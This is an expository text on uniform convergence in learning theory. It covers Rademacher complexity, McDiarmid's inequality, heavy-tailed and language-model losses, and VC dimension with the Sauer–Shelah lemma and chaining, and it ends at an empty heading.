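A single function has zero complexity because its values are as likely to disagree with the signs as to agree with them, while a class that can match any pattern of signs has high complexity. For a bounded loss, uniform convergence holds if R_S of the loss class tends to zero as n grows, at a rate that does not depend on the sample.

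Now suppose that the loss changes at most ρ times as fast as the prediction, which is to say that it is ρ-Lipschitz:

|ℓ(p, y) − ℓ(p′, y)| ≤ ρ·|p − p′| for all predictions p and p′ and every label y.

The contraction lemma states that in this case

R_S(loss class) ≤ ρ·R_S(H).

The proof replaces each loss with ρ times the prediction, one example at a time. With all the signs except σᵢ fixed, averaging over σᵢ gives half of a supremum over pairs of hypotheses h and h′, in which example i contributes ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ) − ℓ(h′(xᵢ), yᵢ). This difference is at most ρ·|h(xᵢ) − h′(xᵢ)|. Swapping h and h′ doesn't change the other terms, so we can drop the absolute value. This leaves the expression we would have had with ρ·h(xᵢ) in place of the loss.

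If predictions and labels lie between 0 and 1, the squared loss has ρ = 2, so shifting a prediction by 0.01 changes the loss by at most 0.02. The loss class of birth-weight predictors rescaled to this range is therefore at most twice as complex as the predictor class.

### One parameter, infinite VC dimension

Without a condition such as Lipschitz continuity, the loss class can be far more complicated than the hypotheses. Let each hypothesis be a number θ from 0 up to but not including 1, let each example be a whole number k ≥ 1, and let

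ℓ(θ, k) = the k-th binary digit of θ.

If each hypothesis is a number in [0, 1) and its loss on example i is its i-th binary digit, the class has one parameter and the loss is always 0 or 1. (A number with two binary expansions gets the one that ends in zeros.) Yet for any m and any bits b₁, …, b_m, the number 0.b₁b₂…b_m has exactly these losses on the examples 1, …, m, so the loss class has infinite VC dimension.

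Uniform convergence fails just as it did for the class of all rules on the whole numbers. If D is uniform over a long range of positions, some θ has the digit 0 at every position drawn and 1 at all the others in the range, and ERM may select it. A learner can still solve the problem trivially by ignoring the data and always choosing θ = 0, which has zero population risk.

The contraction lemma does not apply here because the loss is discontinuous. The binary numbers 0.1000 and 0.0111 differ by 1/16, and adding more ones to the second brings them as close as we like, but their first digits after the point still differ.

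Uniform convergence can still fail when the hypotheses are a simple class of yes-or-no rules. Let each example consist of a number u between 0 and 1 and the index k, and let hypothesis θ answer "yes" whenever u ≥ θ. These cut-off rules have VC dimension 1. If the loss is still the k-th digit of θ, two rules that give the same answer on an example can have different losses. The difference varies with k, so no fixed penalty r(h) accounts for it, and the loss is bounded but not local. *Some model-theoretic consequences of high-arity uniform convergence, part I* (Coregliano and Malliaris, 2026) states a uniform convergence theorem for finitely many labels that requires the loss to be both bounded and local.

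Storing θ in 64 bits makes the class finite, which restores uniform convergence. The finite-class theorem requires 9,932 examples, the same as for a rectangle with 16 bits per edge. Unlike the last digits of an edge, every digit of θ matters, because each fixes the loss on a different example. The 64-bit class still produces every pattern on 64 examples, the largest number possible for a class of 2⁶⁴ functions.

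## What does a bound on the loss buy, and which versions of the property does it make equivalent?

If the loss always lies between 0 and B, replacing one of n examples changes an empirical risk by at most B/n. Hoeffding's inequality uses this fact for one hypothesis at a time, while Colin McDiarmid's 1989 inequality uses it for the whole class together. McDiarmid's inequality shows that several definitions of uniform convergence are equivalent.

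### One example moves the largest gap by at most B/n

McDiarmid's inequality applies to any function g of n independent examples. Suppose that changing the i-th example, with the others held fixed, never changes g by more than cᵢ. Then for every t > 0

P( g(S) − E[g(S)] ≥ t ) ≤ exp( −2t² / (c₁² + … + cₙ²) ),

where E denotes the expected value. The same bound holds for the probability that g(S) is lower than its expected value by t or more.

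The proof tracks the expected value of g given the first i examples, as i goes from 0 to n. This value starts at E[g(S)] and ends at g(S), and given the earlier examples, the change from the i-th example lies in an interval of length at most cᵢ. As in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality, that step contributes a factor of at most exp(λ²cᵢ²/8), and the best choice of λ gives the result. If g is the average of n losses in [0, 1], every cᵢ is 1/n and the inequality reduces to Hoeffding's.

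Now let g be the largest gap in the class,

G(S) = sup_{h in H} |L_S(h) − L_D(h)|.

A sample is ε-representative exactly when G(S) ≤ ε. Replacing one example changes each empirical risk by at most B/n and leaves the population risks alone, so it changes G by at most B/n. (In a graph, one vertex enters many terms of the average, and cᵢ is larger.) Therefore

P( G(S) ≥ E[G(S)] + t ) ≤ exp(−2nt²/B²).

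This bound does not depend on the size of the class. With 1,000 examples and a loss in [0, 1], the largest gap has at most a 1% chance of exceeding its expected value by 0.048, whether H contains ten rectangles or every memoriser. But for the memorisers, the expected value is at least 1/2 at every sample size. Because a bounded loss keeps G(S) close to its expected value in large samples, a class can lack uniform convergence only if E[G(S)] stays large.

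### Small on average, small with high probability, small from some point on

The definition used so far requires G(S) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define uniform convergence by the expected gap instead, and require that

sup_D E[G(S)] → 0 as n grows.

Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, adopts the same definition for any loss in an interval [0, r], but measures sample complexity with ε and δ. For a bounded loss the two definitions agree:

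- If E[G(S)] ≤ η, then with probability at least 1 − δ, G(S) ≤ η + B·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).
- If G(S) ≤ ε except with probability δ, then E[G(S)] ≤ ε + Bδ.

McDiarmid's inequality gives the first implication. The second holds because G never exceeds B. For example, if the loss is at most 1 and the gap is at most 0.05 except with probability 0.01, the expected gap is at most 0.06. Neither implication depends on D, so both carry over to the distribution-free versions.

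Markov's inequality also turns a bound on the expected gap into one that holds with high probability, even if the loss is unbounded. But if the expected gap is η, it only guarantees a gap of at most η/δ with probability at least 1 − δ, and at δ = 0.01 that is a hundred times η. At the same δ, with 1,000 examples and B = 1, McDiarmid's inequality adds 0.048 to η.

A bound on the loss also lets us raise the confidence with only a modest increase in the error tolerance. Suppose a sample of 1,000 papayas is 0.05-representative half the time. The lower tail of McDiarmid's inequality then implies that E[G(S)] is at most 0.05 + √(ln 2/2,000), or about 0.069, and the upper tail implies that G(S) is at most 0.117 in 99% of samples.

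A third version, almost-sure convergence, means that if a newcomer keeps buying papayas forever and recomputes the empirical risks after each one, the largest gap tends to zero with probability one. Summing McDiarmid's bounds over all sample sizes from n onwards bounds the chance that the gap exceeds its expectation by more than t at any of those sizes. The bounds form a geometric series whose sum is finite and tends to zero as n grows. With B = 1 and t = 0.05, 922 papayas are enough to keep the chance of such an excess below 1% at that one sample size, and 1,982 are enough to keep it below 1% for that size and all later ones together. So if the expected gap tends to zero, the gap itself also tends to zero almost surely.

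The converse can fail if almost-sure convergence is required only under each distribution D separately. For the class of all yes-or-no rules on the whole numbers, the largest gap tends to zero almost surely under every D, but no single sample size works for every D. *Crash course on learning theory, part 1* defines a Glivenko–Cantelli class by convergence under each distribution, and adds uniformity over distributions as a separate condition when it turns to learning. To match the distribution-free property, almost-sure convergence must also come with a sample size, the same for every D, after which the gap is unlikely ever to exceed ε.

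### Changing the scale of the loss

Dividing a loss in [0, B] by B gives a loss in [0, 1] and divides every gap by B. A class therefore has uniform convergence for the original loss exactly when it has it for the rescaled loss, with a tolerance of ε becoming ε/B. Subtracting a from a loss in [a, b] gives a loss in [0, b − a] and leaves every gap unchanged, because the constant cancels, so the same argument applies with B = b − a.

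The change affects only constants, but they can be large. If birth weights and predictions lie between 0 and 6 kg, the squared loss has B = 36. For 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, the finite-class theorem still requires 2,442 examples to keep every gap within 5% of the range, but 5% is now 1.8 kg². Keeping every gap within 0.1 kg² requires 790,954 examples, because the requirement grows with (B/ε)².

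### Random signs and the ghost sample

All these versions depend on E[G(S)], which involves the unknown D. Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the losses can match random signs, bounds it from above and below. Let F be the loss class. The upper bound begins with the one-sided inequality

E[ sup_h (L_D(h) − L_S(h)) ] ≤ 2·E[R_S(F)].

Imagine a second sample S′ = (z₁′, …, zₙ′), drawn from D independently of the first. Nobody collects this "ghost sample"; it exists only in the proof. The population risk L_D(h) is the expected value of L_{S′}(h), and a supremum of expected values is at most the expected value of the supremum. So the left-hand side is at most

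E[ sup_h (1/n)·Σ ( ℓ(h, zᵢ′) − ℓ(h, zᵢ) ) ].

Now swap zᵢ and zᵢ′ for some of the indices i. All 2n examples come independently from the same D, so the swap does not change the expected value, but it reverses the sign of the corresponding terms. The expression therefore equals

E[ sup_h (1/n)·Σ σᵢ( ℓ(h, zᵢ′) − ℓ(h, zᵢ) ) ]

for any choice of signs σᵢ, and also for random ones. The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so we can separate the two samples. Each contributes E[R_S(F)], because −σᵢ is just as random as σᵢ.

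This step, called symmetrisation, needs no bound on the loss, as van Erven (2024) points out in *Machine Learning Theory 2024 Lecture 6*. The bound matters only for the concentration of the gap around its expected value. To control errors in the other direction, van Erven applies the same argument to the loss 1 − ℓ, which has the same Rademacher complexity. For a loss in [0, B], the two directions together give, with probability at least 1 − δ,

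G(S) ≤ 2·E[R_S(F)] + B·√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The bound improves on counting hypotheses when many of them predict alike. If 1,000 hypotheses always make the same predictions, their loss class contains a single function and has zero Rademacher complexity. Under the 0–1 loss, the formula requires 1,060 examples for a gap of 0.05 at δ = 0.01, the same as for one hypothesis. This answers Sharan's objection to the union bound. More generally, if the class produces N different patterns of losses on the sample, Massart's lemma gives R_S(F) ≤ B·√(ln N/(2n)).

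The learner can also estimate the complexity from the data. R_S(F) itself changes by at most B/n when one example changes, so a further use of McDiarmid's inequality leads to

G(S) ≤ 2·R_S(F) + 3B·√(ln(3/δ)/(2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 examples, B = 1 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 0.051. The learner still cannot check whether a particular sample is representative, but it can compute a bound that fails on at most 1% of samples. Computing R_S(F) may be hard, because it requires finding the hypothesis whose losses best match the random signs.

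For the lower bound, add and subtract L_D(h) inside the definition of R_S(F). Running the ghost-sample argument backwards bounds the first part by 2·E[G(S)]. What remains is the supremum of L_D(h) times the average sign. As L_D(h) lies between 0 and B, this is at most B when multiplied by the positive part of the average sign, whose expected value is at most 1/(2√n). Hence

E[G(S)] ≥ ½·E[R_S(F)] − B/(4√n).

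Van Erven's version subtracts a slightly larger term, about 0.59·B/√n. Some such term is necessary because, if the class contains only the constant losses 0 and B, every gap is zero but the Rademacher complexity is about 0.4·B/√n. The term tends to zero as n grows, so for a bounded loss, uniform convergence holds exactly when the largest value of E[R_S(F)] over all D tends to zero.

### One-sided and two-sided convergence

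The ghost-sample argument treated the two directions of error separately, and they need not behave alike. ERM is mainly in danger from hypotheses that look better than they are, so one might ask only that

sup_h (L_D(h) − L_S(h))

be small. Under a single distribution, this can hold when the two-sided version fails completely.

Let D be the uniform distribution on [0, 1], and let the class consist of one hypothesis for each finite set A of numbers, with loss 1 on A and 0 elsewhere. A random number almost surely misses any given finite set, so every hypothesis has population risk zero. Empirical risk cannot be negative, so the population risk never exceeds it. But when A is the set of numbers in the sample, the corresponding hypothesis has empirical risk 1, so the two-sided gap is 1 at every sample size. ERM still succeeds because every hypothesis has the same population risk.

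The example depends on this D. If D is spread evenly over N numbers, with N much larger than n, the one-sided version fails too, as it did for the rules on the whole numbers. The set of numbers not drawn has an empirical risk of zero and a population risk of at least 1 − n/N.

The same argument works for any class whose losses are 0 or 1. A class *shatters* a set of points if it produces every pattern of zeros and ones on them. Suppose the loss class shatters arbitrarily large finite sets, and let D be uniform on N shattered points. For any sample of size n, some hypothesis has loss 0 on every sampled point and loss 1 on the rest of the N points, so the one-sided gap is again at least 1 − n/N. A loss class with distribution-free one-sided convergence therefore has a finite VC dimension, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that this is enough for two-sided convergence. For losses with intermediate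 values, the fat-shattering dimension, which requires high and low losses to differ by γ, replaces the VC dimension, and the expected one-sided gap is at least γ − nB/N.

*Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012) defines uniform convergence with an absolute value and later drops the absolute value without proof. The shattering argument justifies dropping it, but only because the definition takes a supremum over all D. Vapnik's "strict consistency" of ERM, by contrast, is equivalent to one-sided convergence for each distribution separately.

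### What fails without a bound

With an unbounded loss, even a single hypothesis can lack a distribution-free sample size. Suppose the hypothesis predicts a number and its loss is the squared error. If a new distribution makes all its errors ten times as large, every gap between empirical and population risk becomes a hundred times as large. Since errors can be scaled up without limit, no sample size keeps the gap small for every distribution. This is why van Erven calls uniform convergence impossible in unbounded regression unless we restrict the distributions.

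Even under one known distribution, a heavy-tailed loss can make the probability of a large error in the empirical risk fall slowly as the sample grows. Let the hypothesis have a prediction error y with P(|y| > t) = 1/t³ for t ≥ 1. Its squared loss X = y² then satisfies P(X > u) = u^(−3/2) for u ≥ 1. The population risk is 3, but the variance is infinite. A single loss of 4n or more raises the average of n losses to at least 4. The probability that the sample contains such a loss is about 0.12% with 10,000 examples and about 0.012% with a million, so a hundred times as much data makes this event only ten times less likely. With a bounded loss, the same increase in data would raise Hoeffding's bound on the probability of an error of a given size to its hundredth power.

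The equivalences between versions can also fail. Let the example k be the number of tosses a fair coin takes to first show heads. Hypothesis j has loss 2ʲ/j if k = j, and loss 0 otherwise. Since k = j has probability 2⁻ʲ, the population risk of hypothesis j is 1/j. In a sample of n, the largest k is usually close to log₂ n, and the empirical risk of the corresponding hypothesis is then of order 1/log₂ n. A slightly longer argument shows that the largest gap between empirical and population risk tends to zero in probability.

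Yet the expected gap is infinite at every sample size. The first example alone gives hypothesis k an empirical risk of at least 2ᵏ/(kn), and the expected value of this bound is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …)/n, which is infinite. The gap also does not tend to zero almost surely. The probability that the n-th example is large enough on its own to create a gap near 1 is of order 1/(n·log n). These probabilities sum to infinity, so such examples keep occurring forever.

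### Clipping and one-sided control

One repair is to replace the loss with min(ℓ, B). The clipped loss is bounded, so all the equivalences apply to it, but it ignores any part of the loss above B. In the heavy-tailed example, clipping lowers the population risk by 2/√B, so reducing this error to 0.1 requires B = 400. Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 42.4 million examples to estimate the clipped risk to within another 0.1 at δ = 0.01, because it uses only the range of the loss. Chebyshev's inequality requires 685,900, because it uses the variance of the clipped loss, which is just 68.6.

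These calculations rely on knowing the tail. Without that knowledge, a learner cannot tell from a finite sample how much risk lies above the cut-off, so *Decision Making with Side Information and Unbounded Loss Functions* restricts both the losses and the distributions.

For ERM with a nonnegative loss, large underestimates of the risk are much less troublesome than large overestimates. The average loss is at least as high as the average clipped loss, so clipping only in the proof is enough to show that large underestimates are rare. In the heavy-tailed example, clipping at B = 16 lowers the mean from 3 to 2.5. If the empirical risk is 2 or less, the clipped average is at least 0.5 below its own mean. By Hoeffding's inequality, this has probability at most exp(−n/512), or about three in a billion with 10,000 examples. An equally large overestimate has a probability of at least 0.12%.

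A union bound over many hypotheses with tails like this one therefore works well for ruling out bad hypotheses whose empirical risk is misleadingly low, and overestimates of risk need to be controlled only for the single good comparator. The argument requires a common limit on the tails, so that one value of B works for all hypotheses and all permitted distributions.

### Moment conditions and relative deviations

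A moment condition limits the tail without setting a maximum loss. Cousins remarks that one can often relax boundedness to sub-Gaussian or sub-exponential conditions, which require large losses to become exponentially rare. An older condition requires an envelope, a single function that is at least as large as every hypothesis's loss on every example and has a finite expected value. The coin-tossing class has no such envelope, because the smallest candidate, 2ᵏ/k, has an infinite expected value.

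Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013), in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*, point out that importance weighting often lacks an envelope too. This technique gives more weight to training examples that are rare in the sample but common where the predictor will be used, and the weights can be arbitrarily large. Instead of an envelope, Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri require each hypothesis to have a finite moment E[ℓ(h, z)^α] for some α > 1.

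Their method starts from the 0–1 loss, where a low error rate is easier to estimate than one near 1/2. Let N be the expected number of different loss patterns that the class produces on 2n examples, and let u² = (ln N + ln(4/δ))/n. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + 2u·√L_S(h) + 4u².

This is a relative-deviation bound, because the permitted gap between empirical and true risk depends on the risk. For 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, it allows a hypothesis with no mistakes on the sample a true error rate of about 0.5%, while the one-sided union bound with Hoeffding's inequality allows 2.4%. At an empirical risk of 20%, the relative bound is weaker than the Hoeffding bound, since it permits a gap of 3.7%. Its two terms explain why the number of examples needed grows as 1/ε when the best hypothesis makes no mistakes and as 1/ε² when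 it makes many, as found earlier.

To handle unbounded losses, Cortes and colleagues consider whether ℓ(h, z) exceeds t, for every hypothesis h and threshold t. The expected loss is the integral, over all t ≥ 0, of the probability that it does. If the error in estimating this probability were the same at every threshold, the total error would be infinite. The relative bound limits the error to a multiple of the square root of the probability, which shrinks as t grows. If the second moment M₂ is finite, the probability is at most M₂/t², so the error bound falls at least as fast as 1/t. The integral of 1/t still grows without limit, but only logarithmically, and the proof stops using the relative bound beyond a high threshold, where the remaining tail is small enough to include in full.

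The result bounds the gap of each hypothesis by a multiple of √M₂, in place of the B for a bounded loss, with a logarithmic factor. For moments of order α between 1 and 2, the error shrinks roughly like n^(−(α−1)/α). The heavy-tailed squared loss has finite moments for every α below 3/2, so the rate comes arbitrarily close to n^(−1/3). The typical error in that example is also of order n^(−1/3), so halving it takes about eight times as much data.

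Vapnik gave one-sided versions of these results earlier, but Cortes and colleagues judge his proofs incorrect and give their own for both directions. *Relative Deviation Margin Bounds (2020)* later improved the bounds for unbounded losses. These results do not restore a distribution-free guarantee, because the learner must know or assume a limit on the moment.

### Capping a language model's loss

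A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss grows without bound as p approaches zero.

The repairs above do not fit this loss well. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) see no obvious sign that the loss has a sub-Gaussian or other well-understood tail. They also consider using each model's own maximum loss, which is finite because there are finitely many inputs. But this maximum grows exponentially with the number of layers and is far too large to use.

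They change the predictor instead. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a mixing weight α between 0 and 1, prediction smoothing replaces each probability p with

(1 − α)·p + α/V.

This mixes the model's predictions with the uniform distribution. Every token then has a probability of at least α/V, so the loss is at most log(V/α). The new loss exceeds the original by at most −log(1 − α), because the new probability is at least (1 − α)·p. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the trade-off in bits is as follows:

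| Mixing weight α | Largest possible loss | Largest increase on any token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.61 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 18.93 | 0.152 |
| 0.01 | 22.25 | 0.0145 |
| 0.001 | 25.58 | 0.0014 |

Dividing α by ten adds only 3.32 bits to the cap. The average loss over a document has the same cap, so documents can serve as the independent examples. The range of the loss is slightly narrower than the cap, because smoothing gives even a certain and correct prediction a small positive loss. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs (2026)*, which uses the same smoothing, gives the width of the range as log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α), or 18.78 bits at α = 0.1.

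The best α depends on how much the range of the loss contributes to the generalisation bound. In the bound of Lotfi and colleagues, a factor C multiplies the range, and C grows with the length of the model's description and shrinks with the number of examples. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale (2025)* minimises the sum of the loss added by smoothing and C·log(V/α), and finds an optimum at α ≈ C/(1 + C). With C = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the uniform distribution gets a weight of about 9%, and the two terms add up to about 2.0 bits per token.

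Smoothing also works outside language modelling. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores (2026)* applies it to forecasts over K labels that must serve many loss functions at once. Smoothing makes the logarithmic losses finite, but the guarantee that includes them has a slower statistical rate.

Unlike clipping, which changes only the loss, smoothing changes the model and keeps the true log loss, so the guarantee covers only the smoothed model. The original model may assign such small probabilities to some tokens in new text that its population risk is far higher than the smoothed model's.

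## Which yes-or-no classes have the property, and how many examples do they need?

The union bound covers finite classes, but there are infinitely many rectangles with real-valued edges. A sample of n papayas can be labelled "tasty" or "not tasty" in at most 2ⁿ ways, though, and two rectangles that give the same labels on the sample have the same empirical risk. So the infinite class behaves like a finite one on the sample, and it has uniform convergence if the number of different labellings it can produce grows slowly enough with n.

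### Counting labellings

The growth function Π(n) is the largest number of labellings that a class produces on any n points. Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced it in their 1968 note, and von Luxburg and Schölkopf call it the shattering coefficient.

A threshold rule labels a papaya tasty if its softness is below some cut-off. If we line up n papayas by softness, the cut-off can fall at either end or in one of the n − 1 gaps between them, so Π(n) = n + 1. An interval rule labels a papaya tasty if its softness lies within some interval, so it picks out a run of neighbouring papayas or none, which gives n(n + 1)/2 + 1 labellings. For ten papayas, thresholds produce 11 labellings and intervals 56, out of a possible 1,024.

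A class shatters a set of points if its functions label the points in every possible way. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if it shatters arbitrarily large sets. To prove that the dimension is d, we must find one set of d points that the class shatters and show that it shatters no set of d + 1. The class need not shatter every set of d points.

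| Class | Numbers that specify a rule | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on a line | 1 | 1 |
| Intervals on a line | 2 | 2 |
| Rectangles in the plane | 4 | 4 |
| Halfspaces in k dimensions | k + 1 | k + 1 |
| Sine rules | 1 | infinite |

A threshold that labels every papaya below a certain softness tasty can give a single papaya either label, but it can't call the softer of two papayas tasty and the firmer one not. Axis-aligned rectangles can shatter four points arranged in a diamond, but they can't shatter any set of five. Four of the five points are enough to include one that is furthest left, one furthest right, one highest and one lowest, and no rectangle can contain those four and leave out the fifth.

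A halfspace is everything on one side of a flat boundary, which is a line in the plane and a plane in three dimensions. In the plane, halfspaces shatter the corners of a triangle, but they can't shatter four points in general position. Four such points either form a convex quadrilateral or have one point inside the triangle formed by the other three. In the first case, no line separates the ends of one diagonal from the ends of the other. In the second, no line separates the inner point from all three corners. More generally, Radon's theorem shows that any k + 2 points in k dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls meet, so no halfspace contains one group and misses the other.

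In these examples the VC dimension equals the number of parameters, but the sine rules have one parameter and infinite VC dimension. Let rule θ answer "yes" at x if sin(θx) > 0, and take the points 2π, 4π, 8π and so on. If θ lies between 0 and 1, the sine at the i-th point is positive if the i-th binary digit of θ is 0 and negative if it is 1, provided we add a final 1 after the digits we need to keep the sine from being exactly zero. To get "yes, no, yes" on the first three points, we use the digits 0, 1, 0 and then the final 1, which gives θ = 0.0101 in binary, or 5/16. We can find such a θ for any labelling of any number of these points, so the VC dimension is infinite.

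### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

Up to n = d, the growth function is 2ⁿ by definition. Beyond d it must be smaller, but one might expect it to be only slightly smaller. The Sauer–Shelah lemma rules this out:

Π(n) ≤ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of n. For n ≥ d the sum is at most (en/d)^d, a polynomial in n. Rectangles can therefore produce at most 4,087,976 labellings of 100 papayas, out of about 10³⁰. For intervals the bound is exact.

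Several people found the lemma independently. Norbert Sauer found it while answering a question from Paul Erdős. Saharon Shelah and Micha Perles needed it for model theory, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis needed it for learning.

One proof shows the stronger result that a collection of labellings shatters at least as many subsets of the points as it has members, counting the empty subset as shattered. If no shattered subset has more than d points, the number of labellings is therefore at most the number of subsets with d points or fewer, which is the sum above.

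The stronger claim follows by induction on the number of points, and it is clear for a single point. If we remove one point x from a set of n points, labellings that differ only at x merge. Let A be the collection of labellings left on the other n − 1 points, and let B contain the members of A that came from two original labellings. The original collection then has |A| + |B| members. By the induction hypothesis, A shatters at least |A| subsets of the remaining points, and the original collection shatters these too. B shatters at least |B| subsets, and the original collection shatters each of these with x added, because every member of B allows both labels at x. Only the subsets from B have x added, so the two groups don't overlap, and the original collection shatters at least |A| + |B| subsets.

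The growth function therefore either equals 2ⁿ for every n or is eventually at most a polynomial in n, so it cannot grow at an intermediate rate such as 2^√n.

### From labellings to uniform convergence

Two rectangles that agree on the sample can disagree elsewhere, so their population risks may differ. The proof therefore needs the ghost sample, which, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf explain, leaves only the labels on finitely many points to consider. The form of symmetrisation proved earlier bounds the expected one-sided gap by 2·E[R_S(F)], where F is the loss class.

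Massart's lemma, used earlier without proof, bounds R_S(F). Suppose the class produces N patterns of zeros and ones on the sample. Subtracting 1/2 from every loss does not change R_S(F), because the random signs average to zero. For one pattern, the average of the signed losses is now a sum of n independent terms, each equal to ±1/(2n). Call this sum X. For any λ > 0, the expected value of exp(λX) is at most exp(λ²/(8n)). The exponential of the largest of the N sums is at most the sum of their exponentials, so

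R_S(F) ≤ (ln N)/λ + λ/(8n).

The best choice, λ = √(8n·ln N), gives R_S(F) ≤ √(ln N/(2n)).

Under the 0–1 loss, the number of loss patterns on a labelled sample equals the number of labellings, because a loss pattern is a labelling with the answers flipped wherever the true label is 1. So N is at most Π(n). Doubling the bound on R_S(F), applying Sauer–Shelah and adding the term from McDiarmid's inequality gives, for n ≥ d and with probability at least 1 − δ,

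G(S) ≤ √(2d·ln(en/d)/n) + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The right-hand side tends to zero and does not involve D. Every class with finite VC dimension therefore has uniform convergence, and the number of examples it needs is at most of order

(d·ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε².

For rectangles, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the VC bound requires about 46,000 papayas. The finite-class theorem requires fewer, 36,549, when a computer stores each edge in 64 bits. The VC bound is the same at any precision, but the finite-class requirement grows with every extra bit and exceeds the VC bound at 82 bits per edge.

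The original proof counts labellings on 2n points because it keeps the sample and the ghost sample together. It bounds the probability of a large gap by a multiple of Π(2n) times a factor that shrinks exponentially with nε². If Π(2n) is polynomial in n, of any degree, this bound tends to zero as n grows with ε fixed. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf state that ERM works if and only if ln Π(n)/n tends to zero.

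For a fixed distribution D, convergence depends on the typical number of labellings rather than the largest. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that the gap tends to zero under D exactly when the expected logarithm of the number of labellings on the sample, divided by n, tends to zero. This explains the earlier example of all yes-or-no rules on the whole numbers. The class shatters every finite set, but a large sample from any single D consists mostly of repeats. If the sample contains m different numbers, the class produces 2^m labellings. The logarithm of 2^m is proportional to m, and m/n tends to zero.

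### How loose is the bound?

Thresholds make a good test because their true behaviour has been known for decades. Suppose every papaya on an island is bad. A threshold rule is then wrong exactly when the papaya's softness is below the cut-off. Its population risk is therefore the distribution function of softness at the cut-off, and its empirical risk is the empirical distribution function at the same point. The largest gap between the two risks, over all cut-offs, is what Glivenko and Cantelli studied.

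With 10,000 papayas there are 10,001 labellings, and the argument above bounds the expected one-sided gap by √(2·ln(10,001)/10,000), or about 0.043. A common version of Massart's lemma omits subtracting 1/2, which doubles the bound to 0.086. If softness varies continuously, the actual expected one-sided gap is about 0.63/√n, or about 0.006 for 10,000 papayas.

Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved a much sharper inequality for distribution functions in 1956, and Massart found its best constant in 1990:

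P(G(S) > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

The right-hand side is the same as in Hoeffding's inequality for a single threshold, so the bound is no looser for infinitely many thresholds at once than for one. At 95% confidence and n = 10,000, it gives a two-sided gap of at most 0.014. The general argument gives 0.057 at the same confidence and sample size, and would need about 216,000 papayas to reach 0.014.

The general proof is loose because it uses only the number of labellings. It treats the 10,001 labellings as unrelated, although neighbouring ones differ on a single papaya. Requiring a guarantee for every distribution doesn't explain the difference, because the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality also holds for every distribution. A worst-case proof like this shows that a certain number of examples is enough. A large number may come from the method of proof, and it isn't evidence that the gap is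 large.

### Chaining

The logarithm in the VC bound comes from treating similar labellings as unrelated. Chaining, which Richard Dudley applied to empirical averages in 1978, removes the logarithm by describing each labelling as a rough approximation followed by smaller and smaller corrections.

For thresholds, line up the sample by softness again. Approximate a cut-off by moving it down to the nearest half of the sample, then correct it to the nearest quarter, the nearest eighth and so on, until it is exact. The correction at step j changes the labels of at most n/2ʲ papayas, and there are at most 2ʲ possible corrections, counting "no change". Massart's lemma in its version for vectors of a given length bounds their contribution to the Rademacher complexity by

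2^(−j/2)·√(2j·ln 2)/√n.

As the steps get finer, the number of corrections grows from a few to thousands, but each one affects fewer papayas, so the random signs make less difference. The terms shrink fast enough for their sum over all j to be finite, so the total is a constant divided by √n, with no factor of ln n.

The constant is large enough that this simple version of the calculation bounds the Rademacher complexity for 10,000 papayas by about 0.05, whereas a single use of Massart's lemma gave 0.021. The logarithm grows so slowly that removing it this way improves the bound only for astronomically large samples.

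For a general class we need a substitute for halves and quarters. Alon and colleagues recall a lemma of Haussler's that supplies one. On any n points, we can choose at most (C/η)^d representative labellings, where C is a universal constant, so that every labelling in the class agrees with some representative on all but a fraction η of the points. The bound on the number of representatives does not depend on n.

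Take η = 4^(−j) at step j. Moving from one representative to the next changes at most a fraction 5·4^(−j) of the labels, and the logarithm of the number of possible moves is at most 2d·ln(C·4ʲ). Massart's lemma then bounds the contribution of step j by a constant times 2^(−j)·√(d·ln(C·4ʲ)/n). The sum over all steps is at most a constant times √(d/n), so the number of examples needed for uniform convergence is at most of order

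(d + ln(1/δ))/ε².

Alon and colleagues credit this result to the combined work of Dudley, Haussler and Michel Talagrand.

### Why no smaller order is possible

Uniform convergence to within ε/2 makes ERM an agnostic learner with excess risk at most ε. If uniform convergence needed fewer than order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples, so would agnostic learning, which the earlier biased-coin argument rules out.

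The term in d comes from placing one coin on each of d shattered points. The term in δ comes from a single coin, with all the probability on one point. The chance that a coin with a bias of order ε lands mostly on its less likely side in n tosses falls only as fast as exp(−c·nε²) for some constant c, so n must be at least of order ln(1/δ)/ε² to bring that chance below δ.

Both constructions work in any class of VC dimension d ≥ 1, because they use only the shattered points. The VC dimension therefore determines the sample complexity of every such class up to constant factors. For example, thresholds and single-point sets on a line both have VC dimension 1, so the numbers of examples they need differ by at most a constant factor.

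The same constructions are still used for newer questions. Zhang (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning*, studies learners that must also give the same answer on any fixed query, except with probability ρ, when retrained on fresh data with the same random seed. On finite and countable domains, the required number of examples is of order (d/ρ² + ln(1/δ))/ε². The replicability requirement therefore multiplies the dimension term by 1/ρ² but doesn't change the confidence term.

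### No free lunch on a shattered set

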